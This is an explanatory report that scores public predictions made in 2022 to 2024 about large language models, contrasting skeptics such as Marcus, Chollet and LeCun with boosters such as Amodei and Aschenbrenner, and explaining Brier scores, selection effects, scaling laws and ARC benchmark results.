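# How predictions about AI made in 2022 to 2024 by skeptics and boosters held up

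## What counts as a checkable prediction and how it is scored

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learn to predict text. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, scientists, executives, investors and economists made many public predictions about which exams LLMs would pass, how many people would use them, whose jobs they would take over and how they would fail. Skeptics predicted that LLMs would do less, or matter less, than enthusiasts claimed, while boosters predicted that they would do more, or matter sooner, than most people expected. Many of the deadlines have now passed, so the predictions can be compared with what happened, but this first requires deciding which predictions to count and how to grade them.

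### Four dates

According to The Jerusalem Post's *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever*, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million registered users within five days. OpenAI (2022) warned in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". People now use the word hallucination for this failure, in which a model presents a false statement as fact.

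OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Fortune). According to the company's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also acknowledged there that GPT-4 still hallucinated.

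OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, eighteen months later, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The gain over earlier models was largest on problems that need many steps. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

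The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026) that, in early December 2026, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a leading index of model ability. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of them as full solutions. AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which Plus Maths covers in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

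These dates matter because the difficulty of a prediction depends on what was known when it was made. In January 2023 it was bold to predict that a language model would pass a bar exam within the year, but by April 2023 one already had.

### Which predictions qualify

A prediction qualifies if a prominent person or organisation made it between 2022 and 2024, its original wording is available, and an outsider can observe the outcome.

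This report covers people who were well known when they made their predictions. Obscure people forecast well too, but picking them out after the results are in would favor the lucky. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right, and anyone who looks afterwards will find that person and credit them with skill. Choosing people for their prominence at the time avoids the worst of this.

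Original wording matters because predictions change as people pass them on. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list posted on a web forum, includes two examples. One entry, filed under October 2028, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "Everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years." Russell was describing what other people expected. The list's compiler added five years to the date of the remark and warned that such speakers might not share the view they were reporting. Another entry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He asked when the last human had been born who would ever grow up to be employable at intellectual work, and suggested 2016 or 2020. The compiler added 18 years to the first date and 14 to the second to get a deadline of December 2034. That is a reasonable reading, but Yudkowsky did not give the deadline himself.

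One entry on the same list comes close to the ideal of an observable outcome. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed giving five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. He put 50% on a typical language model of 2030 solving more of them than the median professor, and working faster on those it solved. This prediction can be scored without asking him what he meant. The entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that within three years people would "either be dead or have a god as a servant". His claim has a deadline, and it is easy enough to observe whether people are dead, but no test exists for whether they have a god as a servant.

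A prediction can still be vague when it comes with a percentage. John Pressman gave an 80% chance that within 6 to 12 months most parties would regard the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, as solved or on the way to being solved. He did not specify who the parties were or who would poll them.

### Capability and impact

Capability predictions are about what a model can do, such as pass an exam, write a working program or avoid making up a citation. Impact predictions are about AI's effects on the world, such as changes in use, revenue, productivity, employment and harm.

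Predictions about capability and predictions about impact need separate scores because different things decide them. A single success by one model under known conditions can settle a claim about capability. Impact also depends on prices, laws, habits and how patient managers are, and it shows up in statistics that arrive months later. A forecaster might have said in early 2023 that a model would pass the bar exam within the year and that law firms would therefore halve their hiring by 2025. GPT-4 passed the exam within weeks, which would have proved the first half right but is no evidence for the second. A single score would hide that the forecaster was right about the technology but may have been wrong about law firms.

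There is some evidence that the gap is general. The annual State of AI Report ends with forecasts for the coming year. By its own grading, its forecasts about AI technology and the people building it have been more accurate than those about dealmakers and governments.

Some predictions about capability are easy to confuse with predictions about impact. "Models will go on hallucinating" is about capability, while "a company will be sued over a hallucination" is about impact. Lawsuits can become more common even if models hallucinate much less, because many more people are using them.

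### Six verdicts

Each prediction gets one of six grades. The predictions in the table are invented, but the outcomes are real and come from the OpenAI announcements above and from user counts. The Jerusalem Post reported the July 2025 count, and 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026) took the others from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Verdict | Meaning | Invented prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened as stated and on time | "A language model will pass a simulated bar exam by the end of 2023." | GPT-4 did so in March 2023. |
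| Partly right | The main event happened, but one stated condition failed | "A model will reach a gold-medal score at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules." | An OpenAI model passed the gold threshold, but only with 10,000 submissions per problem. The rules allow 50. |
| Wrong | The deadline passed without the event, or events contradicted the claim | "By the end of 2024, fewer than 100 million people a week will use ChatGPT." | About 300 million did. |
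| Late | The event happened, but after the deadline | "ChatGPT will have a billion weekly users by mid-2025." | It had about 700 million at the end of July 2025 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. |
| Open | The deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter | "No AI system will run a listed company before 2030." | None has so far. |
| Not checkable | No agreed observation would settle it | "Language models will never truly understand anything." | None possible. |

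The grade most open to dispute is "late". The State of AI Report has no such grade and marks an event that arrives after the deadline as a miss, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The report is right that lateness cannot count as success, since someone who predicts enough events for 2024 will see many of them happen eventually. But it also found that its misses were more often errors of timing than of direction, and predicting the right event two years too early is a different mistake from predicting something that never happens. The "late" grade records this difference while still counting the prediction as a miss.

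The scoring favours boosters because only they can get a softer grade, "late", for a near miss. For example, a booster may predict an event by the end of 2025 while a skeptic predicts that it won't happen by then. If it happens in January 2026, the booster is late and the skeptic is right. If it happens in December 2025, the booster is right and the skeptic is wrong. Near the deadline, the size of the error is therefore more informative than the verdict.

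### Hit rates and probabilities

Most public figures gave no probabilities with their predictions, so the best available summary of their record is a hit rate, the share of settled predictions that turned out right. Suppose someone made ten predictions. Eight are settled, of which three were right, two partly right, two wrong and one late. One is still open and one is not checkable. The strict hit rate is 3 out of 8, or 38%. Giving half credit for each partly right prediction raises it to 4 out of 8, or 50%.

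A hit rate doesn't account for difficulty, so anyone can score well with the uninformative prediction that next year will look like this year. It also doesn't distinguish confident predictions from tentative ones. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said it was "quite likely" that within five years an AI could do most of the work of designing, making and selling a new product. If that doesn't happen, he will have been much more wrong if he meant 90% than if he meant 60%.

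Where forecasters do state probabilities, the Brier score measures how far off they were. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau, to grade forecasts of rain. Take the stated probability f, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. The score for N forecasts is the average:

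Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score used here runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Halving his figures converts them to the 0-to-1 scale.

Here is an invented forecaster who made four predictions in January 2023:

| Prediction | Stated probability | Happened? | Score |
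|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a simulated bar exam in 2023 | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users by the end of 2023 | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users by the end of 2024 | 90% | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| ChatGPT has a billion weekly users by the end of 2024 | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 1.10 / 4 = 0.275. This forecaster leaned the right way on three of the four questions but still scored slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time, because of one confident mistake. Had the forecaster said 60% instead of 90% on the third question, the average would have been about 0.16.

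Brier squared the errors because he wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who hoped to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". If a person believes an event has probability p and announces q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. A person who believes 70% and says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, which rises to 0.30 if they say 100% to sound sure.

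Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts by grouping them by stated probability and counting how often it rained in each group. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster thought it more likely, but the stated probabilities didn't match the frequencies, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Skill also requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In a place where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

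Measuring calibration requires many numerical forecasts. In the debate over language models, these come from forecasting tournaments, in which every entrant puts probabilities on the same questions, and, in less detail, from bets with stated odds. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 breaks even at 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%, so the bet suggests they think they have at least a 75% chance of winning. One bet can show that a person was wrong, and at what odds, but it takes dozens to show that events they consider 75% likely happen about 75% of the time.

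### Why lists of predictions mislead

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some kinds of prediction are more likely than others to be made, noticed or collected. The list *2023 in AI predictions* is a clear example, because readers argued about the effect in the comments. Much of the list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, though no agreed definition exists. One reader objected that the entries leaned heavily towards people who expected AGI soon. The compiler agreed that "there's a selection effect" and explained that distant dates had seemed like the default view, so predictions of them didn't stand out, while people around the compiler kept making specific claims about the next few years.

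The list now has 22 entries. In five of them, the speaker expects AGI to be far off or considers the danger from AI tiny, and the comments show that the compiler added all five only after that objection. One is the economist Robin Hanson's estimate, "Centuries". The compiler also wanted to include Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known skeptic, but found no dated claim in a quick search. The reader still objected, pointing out that several experts had put AGI by 2027 at under 1%. That prediction is as specific as saying that AGI will arrive within three years, because both name the same kind of event and a date.

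Such filtering can make a mostly correct group look mostly wrong, or the reverse. Suppose that in 2023 ten people out of a hundred expect AGI by the end of 2026 and ninety do not, and that a collector records the predictions of eight of the ten and two of the ninety. If AGI does not arrive by then, 90% of the people were right, but only 20% of the recorded predictions were. If it does arrive, 10% of the people were right, but 80% of the recorded predictions were.

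Hindsight also biases the record against skeptics. People can quote a skeptic's "it will never do this" as soon as a model does it, but no event draws attention to a correct "not this year." A fair comparison needs both sides' answers to the same question, which are rare outside tournaments and bets.

Deadlines also skew the results. A prediction that something will happen by a certdate can come true early but can fail only when the date arrives, and the reverse holds for a prediction that something will not happen by then. Seven of the 22 entries had deadlines up to the end of 2026, and none of those seven is among the five late additions. One late addition is Ted Sanders's estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1%. Events could count heavily against that estimate in any year from now on, but they cannot fully support it until 2043.

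## Why skeptics expected language models to disappoint

An LLM writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, adding it to the text and predicting again. It learns to do this from a huge amount of human writing. Gary Marcus, François Chollet, Noam Chomsky and Yann LeCun each argued that either predicting tokens or learning from text would limit what the models could do. Rodney Brooks, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew more on the history of how technologies spread.

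### Failures outside the training data

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, the magazine Nautilus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning, the method behind LLMs, trains large neural networks on examples. Marcus argued that it works by recognising patterns, so it is best suited to tasks where a rough answer will do. His phone could find his rabbit photo because other people's rabbit photos looked similar, and an occasional mistake there did no harm. Mistakes in driving can be dangerous, and he described a Tesla that recognised neither a person standing in the middle of the road nor the stop sign they were holding up. The driver had to take over.

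He saw the same weakness in language. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the start of a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

OpenAI's remedy for such failures was scaling, or using more data and computing power. In 2020 its researchers had found that language models improved along regular curves, known as scaling laws, as they grew. Marcus objected that the curves measured how well a model predicts words, which he did not consider a measure of comprehension. He also objected that they were only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He cited DeepMind research in which improvement on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense became less reliable as models grew.

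Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary software. A program that computes x = y + 2 is right for every y, while a network trained only on examples may fail on unfamiliar values. His best evidence came from a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

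Marcus's argument implied that over the following years bigger models would become more fluent but stay unreliable on unusual cases. He set no deadline, and he was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". GPT-4's bar exam result a year later is evidence against the title taken literally. It is weaker evidence against his main point about unusual cases, because people have written a great deal about bar exams and much of it is in the training data.

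### Skill and intelligence

Chollet, then a Google researcher, had already built a test meant to resist memorisation. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from 2019, consists of puzzles on small grids of symbols. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only things that young children know, such as counting, symmetry and what an object is, but every rule is new. Chollet said average people scored about 85%.

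In June 2024, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why LLMs did very badly on such puzzles. He thinks an LLM stores many small programs learned from human text, and answers a question by fetching the program that fits and running it. He says this is enough to score 95% on a set of school mathematics problems, because a limited number of templates covers them all. Chollet calls this skill, and uses "intelligence" for the ability to put together a new program for a problem unlike any seen before. In his view, a larger model has more skill because it stores more programs, but it is no better at solving new kinds of problems. He also argues that no amount of training data can close the gap, because the world keeps changing.

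Patel objected that people need drilling too, since children spend years on algebra before they can do much mathematics. He also pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Many believers in scaling agreed that models would need some way to think while answering, but expected this to be a simple addition to a large model. Chollet replied that this addition was "the important part".

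Chollet also told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task that was truly new to it. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also noted that OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, and that its cheaper setting cost about $26 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

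He thought nobody could have got this result just by giving GPT-4 more computing power, and a later test supports him. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the older kind, reached only about 10%. But there is also some support for the believers in scaling who had expected thinking time to be easy to add, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model only three months after the interview.

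Marcus also deserves some credit. Chollet's best guess was that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model judging them. That would make it partly similar to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which Marcus had described as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a symbolic search. But Chollet pointed out that o3's "programs" are sentences in ordinary language, so a computer cannot run them and check the result as it could with symbolic code.

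Chollet (2026) made the test harder with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The replays in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show the models abandoning correct hypotheses and keeping wrong ones. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra generally needs about as many moves as a person once it grasps how a game works. The remaining difficulty is therefore mostly in working out the rules, which is where Chollet had said it lay.

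### Prediction without explanation

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (New York Times, 8 March 2023), the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull objected to the whole idea of learning by prediction.

In their 2023 essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that machine learning can describe and predict but not explain. They illustrated the difference with an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that the cause is gravity, and that the apple would not have fallen without it.

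The strongest argument in "The False Promise of ChatGPT" is about what a theory rules out. A child learns a grammar quickly from very little speech, and Chomsky has long argued that this is possible because the human mind can learn only certain kinds of language. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" claims that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, just as they can learn that the earth is flat or that it is round. A program that could have learned any pattern cannot explain why the world shows this one.

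Most of the predictions in "The False Promise of ChatGPT" are hard to score. It said that machine learning systems' predictions would "always be superficial and dubious" and that understanding "cannot" come from programs like ChatGPT, but it offered no test for either claim. One of its examples can be checked by giving a chatbot the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". The essay said a model might well take this to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. It also allowed that the programs could be useful in narrow domains, including computer programming.

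*The False Promise of Chomskyism* (Downes, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared Chomsky to people who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. That comparison answers the scorn for ChatGPT's popularity in Chomsky's essay, but not the essay's argument. A better reply is that a system may have to represent causes to predict well across enough different cases. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, made a version of this point in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. He said studies of the circuits inside LLMs suggest that the models develop their own pathways for doing mathematics without being programmed to. If he is right, training on prediction can produce more than a table of correlations, though a pathway for arithmetic falls far short of a theory of gravity.

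### Errors that compound

LeCun started from the other fact, that LLMs write one token at a time. He set out the argument in a 2023 post that a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The first token is fine with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens with probability

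P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun argued that training can reduce this error rate but not to zero. Halving it only raises the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct from 69 tokens to 138. By this argument, long answers and long chains of reasoning would remain unreliable however large the models became, and the field would need systems that do not generate text one token at a time.

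Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether its two assumptions describe real systems. The first is that errors are independent. LeCun's slides for a New York University seminar, which PPC Land described, include the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption greatly affects how many answers are error-free. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong, or five in an average 500-token answer. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of answers are free of them, but if they all fall in one answer out of ten, with fifty errors in each bad answer, 90% of answers are error-free.

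The second assumption is that a model can never recover. This is plausible for a short factual answer, where a wrong name stays wrong. It is less plausible for a long calculation, where a model can write a faulty step, notice the contradiction ten lines later and start again, because only the final answer counts. Suppose that a text which has gone wrong has a probability r of returning to a correct path at each later token. As the text grows, the chance of being on a correct path then settles at r / (r + e) instead of falling to zero. Here are the figures for e = 1%, with an invented r of 5%:

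| Length in tokens | Chance of being right, no recovery | Chance of being right, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 83% |

Reasoning models behave much more like the last column. In ARC Prize's test, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt on average and solved 75.7% of the puzzles. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, an attempt of that length would have about a 1 in 10²⁴⁴ chance of being correct. LeCun's formula gives 75.7% only if e is about 1 in 200,000. Chollet's explanation, that the model explores many paths and backtracks from bad ones, is more natural. OpenAI also had o3 make several attempts at each puzzle, and the score rose to 87.5% when the number of attempts went from 6 to 1,024.

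This shows that the argument was wrong as a general forecast about long texts, but part of it still holds. To recover from a mistake, a model needs some way to tell a good path from a bad one. Chollet warned that a second model used as the judge may go wrong on unfamiliar problems. Recovery is easier in mathematics and code, where mistakes tend to show up as contradictions or crashes. In a biography of an obscure person, a wrong date may not conflict with anything else in the text.

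### One good performance, and slow deployment

Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has a different complaint, about how people judge AI systems. Someone who sees a stranger do one thing well can usually guess what else the stranger can do. Brooks (2017) listed making the same guess about machines among seven common mistakes in predicting AI, and he applied this criticism to language models after GPT-4 came out.

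In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), Brooks describes struggling to move a piece of software from an older Mac with an Intel-type processor to a newer one with Apple's M1 chip. ChatGPT gave him an explanation that began by referring to the M1, but every detail was correct for the older machine and wrong for the new one. A person who could write that explanation would almost certainly have known which computer it applied to.

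Brooks added that most successful AI systems have a person somewhere in the loop. Programmers told him that ChatGPT made them much more productive even though it was unreliable, because they could spot the bad suggestions. Observers then credit the software with the user's judgment. He expected GPT-type systems to be useful with an alert person involved and bad without one.

Brooks explained why removing the person from an automated system takes so long in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024). He contrasted chess, a closed world in which faster computers could eventually handle every special case, with driving, where cars meet blizzards, tumbleweed and drifting sheets of styrofoam. He argued that people deal with these using abilities unrelated to driving, while a system without those abilities needs training on each case. He also wrote that LLMs "cannot reason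 at all", two months before OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model.

Brooks makes the historical part of his case most fully in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature, that software typically needs twenty years or more to spread even though copies cost nothing, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. Hype moves much faster, and people mistake its speed for that of the other three processes. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway. Waymo, the American leader in driverless cars, is now licensed to run about 4,000 of them in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

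ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users after four years are a counterexample to the twenty-year rule if the rule is about how many people use the software. But Brooks is mainly talking about companies rebuilding their work around it, which a count of users does not measure. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he answered that everyone in his past examples had also thought this time was different. He was less sure in 2023, when he asked whether he was "just pattern matching" after having been right to discount every earlier wave of excitement.

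The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations. They argue that adoption can go no faster than institutions can change their habits, rules and training, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models keep improving.

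### Doubts about capability and doubts about impact

Marcus, Chollet, Chomsky and LeCun were mainly skeptical of AI's capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly skeptical of its impact. Brooks is skeptical of both, and he could be wrong about one and right about the other. For example, LLMs may turn out to reason while companies still take twenty years to reorganise around them.

People who doubt that language models can do a job have reason to doubt that the models will change it much. But someone can expect slow economic change even from capable models, because limited capability is only one of several reasons to expect it.

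Chollet's response to o3 is the clearest published change of mind in this group. LeCun has conceded less. By the time of his debate with Brown, he called LLMs useful and granted that they had superhuman knowledge in text form, but he maintained that predicting tokens works for language, because a dictionary is finite, and fails for the physical world. He had already taken part in a 2023 debate on whether LLMs need sensory grounding, so this was more a shift of emphasis than a new position.

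In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns" again. He later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a narrower claim than its title suggests and a harder one to refute. Brooks repeated his view in August 2026.

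## Why boosters expected rapid progress

Marcus objected that scaling laws were only observations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, calling the success of scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact" that nobody could yet explain. He still expected scaling to keep working, because he had seen the same pattern in one kind of AI after another.

### From speech recognition to scaling laws

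In August 2023, Amodei described his first AI job to Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He had to build the best speech recogniser he could for the Chinese company Baidu. The results improved in a very regular way as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data. He assumed this pattern was specific to speech until he saw it again in robotics and in a program that played the video game Dota.

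Far more data was available for language. Amodei also thought predicting the next word would require a model to learn much else. It needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". To continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary is out of the room, it needs to work out what Mary believes. OpenAI's first GPT model needed only a little extra training to do quite different tasks, which convinced him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere".

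Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured the pattern. Amodei was one of the co-authors. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and tested them on text that the models had not seen. Their measure was the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. (For each token, take the logarithm of that probability and reverse its sign, then average.) The loss L fell as a power of the computing power C used in training, with C₀ a constant:

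L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This is what the formula gives for a model that starts with a loss of 3:

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10,000× | 1.89 | 15% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 22% |

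Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, but the curve's reliability impressed boosters. It held while computing power grew by a factor of 100 million, and changing the shape of the network altered the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could run cheap experiments on small models and extend the curve to estimate how well an expensive model would predict text before paying for it.

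OpenAI soon acted on such an estimate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra computing power on larger models, and this advice led to models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Its slope differs between experimental settings, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local fit and not a universal law. Amodei told Patel that the published curves were "starting to bend". He added that the last small gains might matter most, since they could be the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist.

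### From better prediction to new abilities

Amodei said he could sometimes predict a model's loss to several significant figures, but not when models would learn to add or program. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than a particular day.

Boosters had evidence that abilities grow more smoothly than they appear to. Amodei described models whose probability of answering a sum correctly rose from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they got any sums right. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his essay *Situational Awareness* that, by a suitable measure, OpenAI's models had improved steadily at coding as computing power increased a millionfold.

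He also described a forecast that had badly underestimated progress. In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. The researchers wrote that making models bigger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do by June 2022, and the best model scored 50%, above the top of their range. By 2024 the best scores were over 90%.

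The forecasters were too pessimistic, but the researchers were partly right to call for new algorithms. The 50% score came from a Google model that answered each problem 64 times and took a majority vote, so the gain was not due to more computing power alone.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the case for scaling more strongly. In a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. The scaling laws justified such confidence about a larger model's loss, but the claim that it would be smarter was a reasonable inference from experience with earlier models.

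### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner quantified this reasoning. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year for a decade and a half. He also estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by about the same factor each year. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that data should grow as fast as the model, correcting the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. This reduced the computing power needed by at least a factor of three.

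In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner combined growth in computing power and gains in algorithmic efficiency into one measure, effective compute. He treated an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power as equivalent to having ten times as much of it. He estimated that each trend added about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year and ten-thousandfold in four years.

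His own forecast for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, at about five orders of magnitude, or a hundred-thousandfold. These are his figures, in orders of magnitude:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rate | His range for 2023 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6 |

He predicted another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but the trend alone falls slightly short of that. His best guess was that better algorithms would contribute two orders of magnitude, so a total of five would require three from computing power. He considered two from computing power "very likely" but three only plausible, because three would mean a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more.

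He then added "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had raised the same GPT-4 base model's score on a set of multi-step tasks from 5% to nearly 40% through further training, tools and better supporting software. Aschenbrenner thought the largest remaining obstacle was that models could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, might teach it to plan and correct its mistakes. This guess proved to be a good one when OpenAI previewed o1 three months later.

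His main worry was a shortage of training data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion with duplicates removed. He expected the labs to find a way around the shortage, but wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

### From a number to a researcher's job

Aschenbrenner then extended his argument from effective compute to jobs. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size, he argued, should produce a model as good as someone with a PhD, and unhobbling should turn that model into a colleague. He described an AI researcher's job as "fairly straightforward", consisting of reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible"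 that models could do this job by 2027.

This is the weakest step in the argument because it goes from orders of magnitude, which are measured, to school grades, which are impressions. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a good student from a good researcher. The scaling law predicts that ten thousand times more computing power cuts the loss by 37%, but not whether that is enough to do research. Amodei had already told Patel that intelligence had turned out not to be a single scale. Models of 2023 were close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter e, yet they made silly mistakes in simple proofs.

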